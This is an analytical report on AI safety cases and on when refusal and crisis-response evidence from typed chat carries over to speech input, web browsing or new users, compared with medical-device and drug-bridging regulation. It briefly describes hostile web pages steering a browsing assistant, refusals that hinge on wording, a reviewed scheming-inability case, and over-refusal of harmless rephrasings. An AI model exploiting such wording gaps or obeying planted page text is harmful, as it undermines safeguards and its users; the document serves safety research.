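# When safety evidence for an AI system carries over to a new kind of input or a new use

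## What a safety case is, and what a new input or use does to it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have tried to write them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. But AI products change faster than nuclear plants. A developer may gather evidence about a model that reads and writes text, and a few months later the same model takes spoken questions, clicks through web pages for its user, or answers patients' questions in a hospital. Only some of the old evidence applies to the new product. Regulators of drugs and medical devices have long dealt with similar problems, such as whether the results of a trial in adults apply to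 children, or whether a device needs new tests after a design change.

### The parts of a safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator set the goal, and the firm that built and ran the plant, which knew it best, had to argue that it had met the goal. The offshore oil industry did the same after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. A much-cited definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56 requires the system to be acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Read strictly, this means that a developer who changes the application or the environment still has evidence from the original setting but no longer has a safety case.

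Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that it cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence is the test results, data and other facts that people can check. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the case holds. They say the developer should specify the system and its safeguards, who gets access and how, any time limit, the assumptions, the uses the case excludes (such as medical diagnosis) and which later changes would require an updated case. Their sketch of a case for a current model aims to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten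 million per year. The sketch also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of extra training. Once the model passes those margins, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

Some of the evidence in a safety case is about the setting rather than the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects developers to combine experiments, mathematical arguments, a motivated team's failed attempts to break the safeguards, and evidence about the deployment context. The deployment context covers who uses the system, for what, with which tools and under what supervision, and evidence about it carries over least well to a new input or use.

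Developers do not always state clearly what a safety case covers, and without a written limit nobody can tell whether a new feature falls outside it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share. Although the document was unusually explicit, the six reviewers could not establish whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. They drew their own diagram of the deployed system, with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests had covered only the language model. DeepMind had also extended the case to "immediate successors" within four months, without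 tying that limit to anything measurable.

A more general complaint is that safety cases turn into paperwork. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and note that the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 made the same complaint. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers write the case around the time of release, whereas other industries maintain it from design to decommissioning. This matters for extensions because, if a developer stops updating the case at launch, it won't record later changes such as the addition of speech input.

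### An example: a text assistant gains speech, then a browser

Suppose a developer sells an assistant that reads and writes text, and an independent reviewer has accepted its safety case. The developer claims that the assistant refuses seriously harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon, and that it replies safely to people in crisis, so that someone who writes about suicide gets a careful answer and a route to human help. The evidence for the first claim is a refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model declines) of 99 percent on a large set of typed requests. The evidence for the second is clinicians' ratings of replies to typed messages. The stated assumptions are that users are adults who type, that a separate filter program reads every request and reply, and that the assistant can do nothing except answer.

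The developer now adds speech input. Some months later, it lets the assistant use a web browser to open pages, fill in forms and press buttons.

Typed chat is the reference setting, where the developer gathered its evidence. Speech is a target setting, and browsing becomes one later. Extrapolation is using the typed results to support a claim about speech. Bridging evidence is new evidence from speech that shows how far the typed results apply there. The 99 percent figure is still true after speech launches, but the argument can no longer rely on the claim that the test requests resemble the requests users send.

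### Three kinds of extension

A developer can add a modality (a kind of input or output, such as speech or images), add powers to act, or offer the system to new users or a new sector. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) covers all three in its list of possible sources of large-scale risk: processing several modalities, using tools, the number of users, the vulnerability of the environment, and use for purposes that do not suit the model. A developer that signs the Code must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would fail. It must also update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been "materially undermined", though this wording leaves open the hard question of which changes are material. If the change is deliberate, the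 developer must finish the update before release. The European Commission describes the safety chapter, which contains these duties, as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

In the standard engineering terms that Feakins and colleagues use, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety case for an assistant depends on the hazards, the model's behaviour, the safeguards around the model, and exposure, meaning how many people encounter a failure, how often, and what state they are in. It helps to ask which of these each new input or use changes.

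| Extension | Hazards | Behaviour | Safeguards | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New modality (speech) | Mostly the old ones, plus mishearing | **Main doubt:** the same request arrives by another route | A text filter needs a transcript to read | Some growth, as people who do not type join |
| New powers to act (browser) | **Main change:** wrong purchases, leaked data, hostile web pages | The model must decline to act as well as to answer | No person reads each reply before it takes effect | Errors take effect at once |
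| New users or sector | Some new ones, such as a wrong dose in a hospital | Same model, different requests | Same safeguards, built for other people | **Main change** |

An invented example shows why behaviour and exposure need separate treatment. Suppose the text assistant receives 10,000 seriously harmful requests each month and refuses 99 percent of them, so it answers 100. If the refusal rate for speech is 97 percent and the number of requests is the same, it answers 300. It also answers 300 if the rate stays at 99 percent but a new market triples the number of harmful requests. A paired test, which puts the same request to the model in both settings, can catch the drop to 97 percent, but no test of the model will catch the tripling, because the model has not changed. The developer would have to study the assistant's users to find it. The crisis claim is even more sensitive to exposure,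 since an assistant that moves from an office to a student counselling service may meet more people in danger in a week than it used to meet in a year.

The old evidence is mostly irrelevant when the model uses the browser. The model then acts through tool calls, which are instructions that make other software do something, but the developer measured its refusal rate on answers. Harm can also occur without a malicious user, because a web page can contain text that the model takes for an instruction. The typed tests included no web pages.

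Real launches mix the three kinds. Speech brings in children and people who cannot read well, so a developer that adds it has probably added new users as well as a new modality.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by estimating which token is likely to come next. To teach it to refuse, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers, and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the desired replies become likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which only about 5 percent of the examples were refusals, yet the model then replied safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

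Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring model grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *r* = *h* × *s*. A plainly unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, while a refusal that directs the user to something useful can still get a substantial reward. OpenAI made the change because the older method taught models to judge the intent behind a request, which made them sensitive to phrasing. For example, its earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a request for the same information with a blunter opening.

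Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training requests and removed only the harm, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before refusal training, one model declined about 4 percent of these harmless versions. After training that included ordinary examples, it declined 71 percent, or 45 percent with looser paraphrases. The model had therefore learned to refuse partly because of innocent wording that appeared alongside the harm. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found that the method, as well as the data, changes how the model computes a refusal internally. Two assistants with the same refusal rate on text may therefore behave differently once the input changes.

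If refusal depends partly on wording, a system that refuses a typed request may not refuse a spoken one with the same meaning. Whether it does depends on how the system processes the incoming audio.

### How speech and images reach the model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model rewrites these lists, and the last layer produces the next token. The lists are the model's internal representation. Speech input must also be converted into such lists.

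The simplest route is to transcribe speech with a speech recogniser and give the model the transcript. *AuRA* (2026) describes this design as practical but notes that the transcript becomes a bottleneck. For the developer in the example, the text filter still works and the model still receives text, apart from recognition errors, but the transcript leaves out the shaking voice of a person in crisis.

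Most models that take sound or images use an encoder, a separate network already trained on audio or pictures, to turn the recording or image into lists of numbers (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). A connector, usually a small network, then maps those numbers into the space the language model uses for its own tokens. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes training a connector on 180 billion tokens of speech transcription, with the encoder and language model frozen. None of that training is about harm. The connector learns to help the model transcribe speech, so any refusal of a spoken request has to come from what the model already learned in text.

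A few recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B splits sound into 40-millisecond slices and passes each one through a single linear transformation. Harwath and colleagues found that the first 12 of the model's 48 layers still act much like an encoder, since the representation of the audio in those layers barely changed when they swapped the accompanying text and image. But Google trained the model from scratch without a separate encoder, so it isn't built on an older text model that has its own safety evidence.

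Speech models sometimes come close to simply turning speech into text internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with pipelines that transcribe the speech and then answer using the same language model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Ultravox agreed with its pipeline at 0.93 when sorting news stories, while Qwen2-Audio scored 0.54 when judging sentiment. These tasks are unrelated to safety, but the results suggest that adding speech changes different products in quite different ways.

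A reviewer should probably ask early on whether the developer changed the language model's weights. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) studied models that take 3D shapes as input. Training only the connector left the language model unchanged, by definition, while training both together made the language model's existing abilities drift. They measured abilities, not refusals, but the implication for a safety case is fairly direct. If the developer adds speech input without changing the language model's weights or the safeguards, the results from typed tests still hold for typed requests, and only spoken requests are in doubt. If the developer trains the connector and language model together, the text assistant has to be rechecked too.

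Browsing works the same way. The model receives a page as text or as a screenshot and replies with a tool call. If the developer chose screenshots, the browser also adds a new modality.

### The question that divides the five views

The developer has good evidence about typed chat and wants to make the same claims about speech and then browsing. How much may the old evidence count towards the new claims, and who has to show that it counts?

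One view is that existing safety evidence carries over to a new input or use unless someone can point to a difference that matters for safety. Supporters of bridging studies would let the developer rely on that evidence only after a smaller, targeted study in the new setting has shown how far it applies. A stricter camp treats each new use as a new claim that needs its own evidence, however well the system did elsewhere. Others would have the developer and the reviewer agree beforehand which changes are allowed, which tests each change must pass, and what scores it needs. Some critics doubt that rules made for drugs and devices should be borrowed for AI at all, because those rules assume a more stable and better understood product than an AI model.

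## The view that evidence carries over unless a difference matters

Supporters of this view put the burden of proof on whoever wants new tests. A reviewer who wants tests of typed input repeated for speech has to name a difference between typing and speaking and explain how it could lead to harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has handled most of the new medical devices it reviews in roughly this way since 1976. Drug regulators reason similarly about copies of biological drugs, and AI developers have had a similar option under the European Union's code of practice since July 2025.

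### The case for the presumption

Repeating tests is expensive. Companies that copy a biological drug have often had to run a trial comparing the copy's effect on patients with the original's. Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026) puts such a trial at one to three years and about $24 million. FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs* reports an FDA estimate that cutting back on these trials could save a company up to $150 million and two to four years. The $150 million figure is an upper limit, which may partly explain why it is so much higher.

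AI tests are cheaper, but AI products change far more often. The EU code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to evaluate a model for most of the large-scale risks the code covers. A developer that released a new feature every month and repeated every evaluation would be testing almost constantly. People who can't read or type well would also have to wait longer for speech input.

A repeated test can also be too insensitive to detect a real difference. If 60 percent of patients respond to a drug and 55 percent respond to a copy of it, a standard trial would need about 1,500 patients on each drug to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. Comparing the two molecules directly with laboratory instruments may reveal the cause much sooner. Saving money is therefore only part of the argument for the presumption. Testers also have limited time, and it makes sense to use it on whatever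 is different in the new setting.

### How FDA decides that a device is substantially equivalent

Under the US 510(k) process, a company that wants to sell a new low- or medium-risk device must notify FDA at least 90 days beforehand and show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. Some device types are exempt. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the company to show safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency relies partly on its earlier judgement of the predicate, and it asks for more evidence the more the new device differs from the predicate in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness.

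The reviewer begins with the predicate. This can be a device that was legally on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress passed the modern device law, and that doesn't need premarket approval. It can also be a device that FDA has moved out of the high-risk class, or one that itself came through the 510(k) process. A company needs only one predicate. It may cite several, but it can't claim the same intended use as one device and the same technology as another that has a different use.

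The reviewer next considers intended use, meaning the device's general purpose. A new indication, such as a different disease or group of patients, creates a new intended use only when it raises different questions of safety or effectiveness, so that comparison with the predicate is no longer informative. FDA gives the example of a surgical device that doctors have used only on external injuries. If the maker proposes using it inside a body cavity, the reviewer may not learn enough about infection from the predicate. In another example, a company with clearance for a tool that destroys heart tissue wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For the predicate, the question was whether the tool destroys tissue safely. The new use adds the question of whether a maze of the resulting scars stops the irregular heartbeat. FDA also tells reviewers to look closely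 at moves from adults to children and from hospital to home.

If the intended use is the same, the reviewer compares the technology. Differences are common and usually acceptable. For a knee implant with a new coating, the reviewer asks the same questions as for one with an old coating, such as whether the body tolerates the material and whether the implant stays fixed. But if a company replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser, the reviewer has to ask what the heat does to the embryo. That question never applied to the mechanical tool, so FDA would find the laser not substantially equivalent, and the company would have to use a more demanding route.

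Even when the questions are the same, the company has to show that the answers are good enough. FDA starts with descriptions and laboratory tests, moves to animal studies if those fall short, and asks for clinical data last. In 2014 its main device office requested clinical data for fewer than 10 percent of submissions. By law, the agency may request only the minimum information it needs. The presumption therefore allows testing but keeps it small and focused on the difference.

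### When a change to a marketed device needs a new submission

Manufacturers keep changing their devices after clearance, and software makers do so constantly. US regulations require a new submission when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or makes a major change to its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this into a series of questions. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, probably needs no submission. For anything else the company asks whether the change:

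- creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control;
- requires a new or altered safeguard against serious harm;
- could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job.

A yes to any of these means that the company probably has to submit.

Under the guidance, a company must make a new submission to FDA if a change could significantly affect safety, even if the change is an improvement or the company's own tests go well. The company must compare the changed device with the version FDA last cleared, so a series of small updates can together require a submission even if no single update would have.

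Companies and regulators have fought over where to draw this line. In 2011, FDA published a draft revision of its general guidance on device changes. According to the National Law Review, the draft caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again.

### How a trial in one disease supports approval for others

Living cells produce biological drugs such as antibodies, so a copy is never identical to the original. A biosimilar is a copy close enough that regulators expect no meaningful difference in patients. *FDA Approves Aflibercept-Cyyn, Interchangeable Biosimilar to Eylea* (Atta, 2026) reports a typical approval. The company's trial compared the copy with the original in 413 patients with wet macular degeneration, an eye disease. The FDA approved the copy for that disease and for diabetic retinopathy and two kinds of swelling in the retina.

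Laboratory tests show that the molecules match, and a trial in one disease finds no meaningful difference in patients. On this reasoning, if the drug works in the other diseases through mechanisms that those comparisons cover, a second trial would probably find no difference either.

Biosimilars are a weaker precedent for AI than they first appear, because the original drug has already been through trials in the other diseases. Those trials supply the evidence that the treatment works in each disease, and only the finding that the copy behaves like the original has to carry over. An assistant that gains speech has no such second source of evidence, because nobody has tested the original assistant on speech.

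FDA now proposes to drop even the single comparative trial in many cases. Its draft guidance of October 2025 covers when companies can do without one (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars*). The conditions listed in Drug Topics' *FDA Releases Biosimilar Guidance Pushing to Streamline Development* (2025) include a highly purified product, laboratory tests that characterise it well, and a feasible study of drug levels in the body. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study* adds that FDA has withdrawn its 2015 guidance on the subject because its scientific understanding has changed. By March 2026 FDA had approved 82 biosimilars, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Releases Updated Guidance on Biosimilar Development*, and was proposing to cut back on some of the drug-level studies as well.

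Doctors inject aflibercept into the eye and little of it reaches the blood, so a study of blood levels reveals little about what the drug does in the retina. This makes a trial in patients harder to replace.

Regulators sometimes disagree about whether a difference matters. Infliximab is an antibody that treats both arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease. The maker of its first biosimilar, a close copy, tested it in one trial of 606 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and another of 250 with a form of spinal arthritis. In 2013 the European regulator approved the copy for all of the original's uses. Health Canada approved it for the joint and skin diseases in January 2014 but refused Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Laboratory tests had found that the sugars attached to the copy differed slightly from the original's, which weakened its binding to a receptor on certain immune cells.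 Health Canada thought the weaker binding might matter in the bowel even if it did not matter in the joints.

In June 2016, after a further submission, Health Canada approved the copy for the bowel diseases too. Ye and colleagues later ran the missing trial with 220 patients and reported it in *Efficacy and safety of biosimilar CT-P13 compared with originator infliximab in patients with active Crohn's disease* (2019). After six weeks, 69.4 percent of patients on the copy had responded, compared with 74.3 percent on the original. That met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, although the margin of error allowed for the copy's response rate to be about 17 percentage points lower.

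Both sides can use this case. Health Canada objected in the way the presumption requires, by naming a specific difference, explaining how it could matter, and withholding approval only for the diseases concerned. But it seems to have been wrong, or at least overcautious, and Canadian patients with bowel disease waited almost two and a half years longer for the approval.

### The EU code's version for AI models

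The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of that chapter and a statement from its chairs, who assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

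The chapter deals with what the Act calls systemic risks. Developers must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also assess any others they identify. They needn't repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Appendix 2 also lets a developer skip some of the code's duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

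A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code came out, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

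The new model then has to pass three tests against it:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
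3. There is no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable ground to think the risk has risen.

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

If a model passes, its developer doesn't have to use independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report's routine six-monthly update, but it must still update the report after a material change. The developer still has to assess the risks itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do everything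 it skipped.

The resemblance to FDA's process is close, but the two differ in who decides and in what the finding is worth.

| | FDA's substantial equivalence | Appendix 2 of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare with | A legally marketed device that doesn't need premarket approval | A model that passed the full assessment, or one that predates the code |
| Older products | Devices on sale before 28 May 1976 can qualify | Models on the market before 10 July 2025 can qualify |
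| Use | Same intended use | No materially different risk scenario |
| Technology | No different questions of safety or effectiveness | No known difference likely to raise the risk materially |
| Test results | As safe and effective as the predicate | No more capable than the reference model |
| Who decides | FDA, before sale | The developer, with a written justification |
| What it gains | Sale without full approval | Fewer outside checks and less publication |
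| If the old product fails later | The new device normally keeps its clearance | Six months to find another reference model or meet the full duties |

The code is stricter about reference models that turn out badly. It may also prevent long chains of comparison, because a model that skipped part of the full assessment apparently hasn't completed it and so couldn't serve as a reference for the next model. The code isn't explicit about this, however, and models that predate it can serve as references without ever having gone through its assessment, much as devices from before 1976 can.

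The code looks weakest as a guide to new kinds of input in its use of test results. FDA asks whether the new device is as safe as the old one, but the code's benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a model can be no more capable than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmful requests. Only the last test covers refusals, and it covers only "known" differences. A developer that has never measured refusal of spoken requests doesn't know of any difference. The safety margin and the reference to foreseeable risk ought to discourage developers from leaving refusals unmeasured, but the code sets no number for either.

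### Drifting predicates and recalled devices

Small declines in safety can add up over a chain of comparisons. Suppose a reviewer accepts each new version of the text assistant if its refusal rate is at most half a percentage point below the previous version's. After six versions, the rate can fall from 99 to 96 percent. The assistant then answers 400 of every 10,000 harmful requests instead of 100, even though every version passed its comparison. FDA's rule about comparing a changed device with the last cleared version limits this drift between clearances, but each new clearance resets the baseline.

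Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known case. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the predicates of one such hip, DePuy's ASR XL, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. It cited data showing that about one in eight patients needed a repeat operation within five years. RAPS's *FDA issues guidance on substantial equivalence* attributes the problems to a failure to fully appreciate how new versions of a device differed from earlier ones.

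The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, reviewed the 510(k) process at FDA's request in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Its committee noted that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the pre-1976 devices at the start of the chains. It concluded that the process could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any earlier device, and recommended replacing it.

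Later studies examined predicates that had been recalled. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) Pathway and Risk of Subsequent Recalls* (Kadakia et al., 2023) covered devices in the most serious class of recall, where serious injury or death is a reasonable possibility. Of the 127 devices recalled between 2017 and 2021 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44 percent) had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Compared with matched controls, devices with such predicates had about 6.4 times the risk of a serious recall. FDA bars a predicate that it has forced off the market or that a court has found to violate the law, but most recalls are voluntary and don't trigger this bar.

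AI devices have the same problem in a different form. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices it studied had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. Reviewers of a conventional image viewer, for example, would have had no reason to ask about training data.

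Defenders reasonably reply that serious recalls are rare. Kadakia and colleagues found 156 devices with such recalls in five years, while FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through this process. Defenders can also point out that some kinds of device are riskier than others, so a new infusion pump and its predicate may both be recalled without one causing the other. The Institute of Medicine's committee itself stressed that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe. FDA kept the process but tightened it. Its 2014 guidance bars manufacturers from relying on one predicate for a device's intended use and another for its technology, and in 2016 the agency began to require full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

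Defenders of this view can also argue that the hip disaster happened because reviewers applied the rule badly. The differences between the hips did matter, and a careful reviewer should have asked about them. That is true, but it means the presumption is only reliable if reviewers can spot the differences that matter. Engineers at least know which properties of a hip implant to compare, while a developer that adds speech to a language model may not know which changes inside the model affect refusals.

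### Speech and browsing under this view

Suppose the developer in the running example adds speech by transcribing it and passing the transcript to an unchanged model. The typed assistant is a valid predicate because an independent reviewer accepted its safety case, and the intended use is the same. Since the model and the filter still work on text, the main new question is whether transcription errors can cause harm, which the developer can answer with a fairly small test. The presumption works well here, and the developer would probably learn very little from repeating all the typed tests.

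The crisis claim is less clear. A transcript leaves out a shaking voice, but so does a typed message, so the developer can argue that the assistant gets no less information than before. A reviewer might reply that people write about suicide more explicitly than they speak about it. That would be a specific difference that could plausibly lead to harm, so under this view the developer would need to provide some evidence about it.

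If the developer instead trains an audio encoder together with the language model, FDA's questions about software changes already suggest that a new submission is needed. The text filter can't process raw audio, so the assistant needs a new safeguard against serious harm, and the new training may have weakened the old refusals. Under the EU code, the missing filter would be a known difference in safeguards, which the developer could fix by transcribing the audio for the filter. But if the model's refusal rate on spoken requests had fallen to 97 percent, the code's benchmarks wouldn't detect the drop.

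Under this view, safety evidence from typed chat clearly does not carry over to browsing. With a browser, an assistant that could only answer can now buy things and send messages, which is a new intended use, and hostile web pages raise a question that never applied to typed chat. The EU code's test for new risk scenarios would probably give the same result.

The two systems treat a change of users differently. If a university gives the assistant to its student counselling service, a reviewer following FDA's guidance would look closely, because both the population and the setting have changed. The code's benchmarks would show no change, since the model is the same. Its test for new risk scenarios might catch the move, but only for the large-scale risks the code covers, and a poor answer to one student in crisis is unlikely to count as one of those.

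## The view that a bridging study should fill the gaps

The presumption that evidence carries over works only if someone has already looked for differences between the old setting and the new one, so supporters of bridging studies would require the developer to look first. They would count old evidence to the degree that the two settings are alike and use new studies only to address what is still unknown. Drug regulators have taken a similar approach since the 1990s, both when a company brings a drug to a new region and when it extends results in adults to children.

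### The case for partial transfer

*Consideration for Assessing Data/Models/Tools Expiration Supporting Drug Development and Clinical Decision Making* reports that more than 80 percent of the drugs used in children once lacked adequate label information on safe and effective use. That was before the US passed laws on the subject in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the EU in 2007. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway. A demand for complete evidence can leave people with almost none if companies don't meet it and people use the product anyway. Something similar could happen with the assistant in the running example. If the developer holds back speech for a year of testing, some users will dictate to the text version through their phones, which nobody will have tested either.

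The opposite mistake is to run trials that produce no new knowledge. Every trial exposes children to some risk, and some of them may get a placebo. In *Study: Extrapolation used in more than half of pediatric drug labeling changes*, Schneider (2023) reports on work by a team led by Jingjing Ye of the drug company BeiGene. The team describes extrapolation as a way to identify the gap in knowledge between two populations and recruit only the children needed to fill it.

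Most new settings are partly like the old one, so a reviewer who can only accept or reject the old evidence as a whole will often have to throw away useful information.

### When a company takes a drug to a new region

Drug regulators used to ask companies to repeat much or all of their foreign research locally. In 1998 the EU, Japan and the US adopted a guideline called E5 to reduce this duplication. They wrote it through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998) is the European text of E5.

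Foreign evidence has to meet the new region's standards before it can carry over. The evidence, called a "complete clinical data package," must include well-controlled trials that establish the dose, the benefit and the side effects, and it must show how the body handles the drug in people like those in the new region. A bridging study can't make up for weak foreign trials, and in the same way it couldn't make up for an AI developer's poor typed tests.

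The company then works out how sensitive the drug is to differences between populations. Some differences are intrinsic, such as genes, age, body weight and kidney function. Others are extrinsic, such as diet, smoking, medical practice and the way local hospitals run trials. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if:

- the body breaks it down mainly through one pathway, especially one whose enzymes vary genetically;
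- a small change in dose has a large effect;
- patients are likely to take it with several other medicines;
- people are likely to use it inappropriately, as with painkillers and tranquillisers.

No single property determines which study is needed, and E5 leaves the choice to judgement. If the drug is insensitive and medical practice is similar, the company may need no bridging study. If the drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but doctors know this type of drug and use it in similar ways, a small study of a short-term effect may be enough. The company will usually need a controlled clinical trial if there are doubts about the dose, if medical practice differs, or if the type of drug is unfamiliar in the new region.

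One successful trial should normally be enough. If patients respond similarly, the foreign evidence carries over. If they need a different dose to get a similar result, the evidence can often still carry over with the dose adjusted. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company has to run more trials.

A company may need a separate safety study, because a trial large enough to show a benefit can be too small to detect serious side effects. E5 suggests about 300 patients for side effects that occur in around 1 percent of people, which gives roughly a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The company may also need a separate study if the foreign data include a serious case, or if foreign doctors may have reported side effects differently. It can run a small safety study first, to check that serious harm isn't common before it exposes more people in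 the main bridging trial.

Rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows how this works. Doctors give it to people with atrial fibrillation to prevent strokes, but it can cause bleeding. The global trial tested 20 mg a day, while the Japanese trial used 15 mg. Hirano, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development*, report that drug levels in the blood were 1.4 to 1.5 times higher in Japanese volunteers, and that body weight explained only part of the difference. There was also an extrinsic factor. Tanigawa, Kaneko and colleagues (2013), in *Model-based Dose Selection for Phase III Rivaroxaban Study in Japanese Patients*, note that Japan preferred weaker anticoagulation, particularly for elderly patients.

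That trial enrolled 1,280 patients and compared rivaroxaban with warfarin, the older treatment. Rivaroxaban met the trial's standard for bleeding. BioCentury's *Xarelto meets safety endpoint in Phase III AF trial* (2011) also reports 51 percent fewer strokes and related clots. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Bayer, the drug's maker, said the trial was too small to test for one. According to CPHI Online's *Bayer's Rivaroxaban Submitted for Approval in Japan*, Bayer based its application on both this trial and a global one. The global trial had more than 14,000 patients, according to PharmAsia News' *Results For Bayer's Xarelto In Japanese Phase III Trial*. The local trial therefore dealt with bleeding, while the evidence that the drug prevents strokes came mainly from the global trial, most of it at a higher dose.

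Most drugs need less adjustment. Hirano and colleagues looked at 74 drugs that nine companies launched in Japan between 2009 and 2019. For 69 of them, the company and the regulator saw little or no clinically important ethnic difference, though this includes some drugs with too little data to judge. The other five reached blood levels 1.4 to 1.9 times higher in Japanese or Asian volunteers, and four of those have a different dose in Japan. The survey came from an industry group that wanted fewer Japanese studies, but large differences do seem to be uncommon.

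Uncommon differences can still be dangerous. The lung cancer drug gefitinib causes interstitial lung disease, a serious inflammation of the lungs, in some patients. *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs* notes that the reported rate was higher in Japan than overseas. Anyone who relied on the foreign rate would have underestimated the danger to Japanese patients.

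As evidence has built up, some regulators have asked for fewer new studies. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor to the drug industry, reports that since December 2023 Japan has generally waived the separate early-stage Japanese study if foreign data show comparable safety. China's 2020 rules also allow waivers, but according to *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States*, a company must run a bridging study if ethnic sensitivity is a concern or if nobody has investigated it. That last condition is the main disagreement with the presumption, because the EU code's test for "known" differences favors the developer when nobody has investigated them.

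### How adult evidence extends to children

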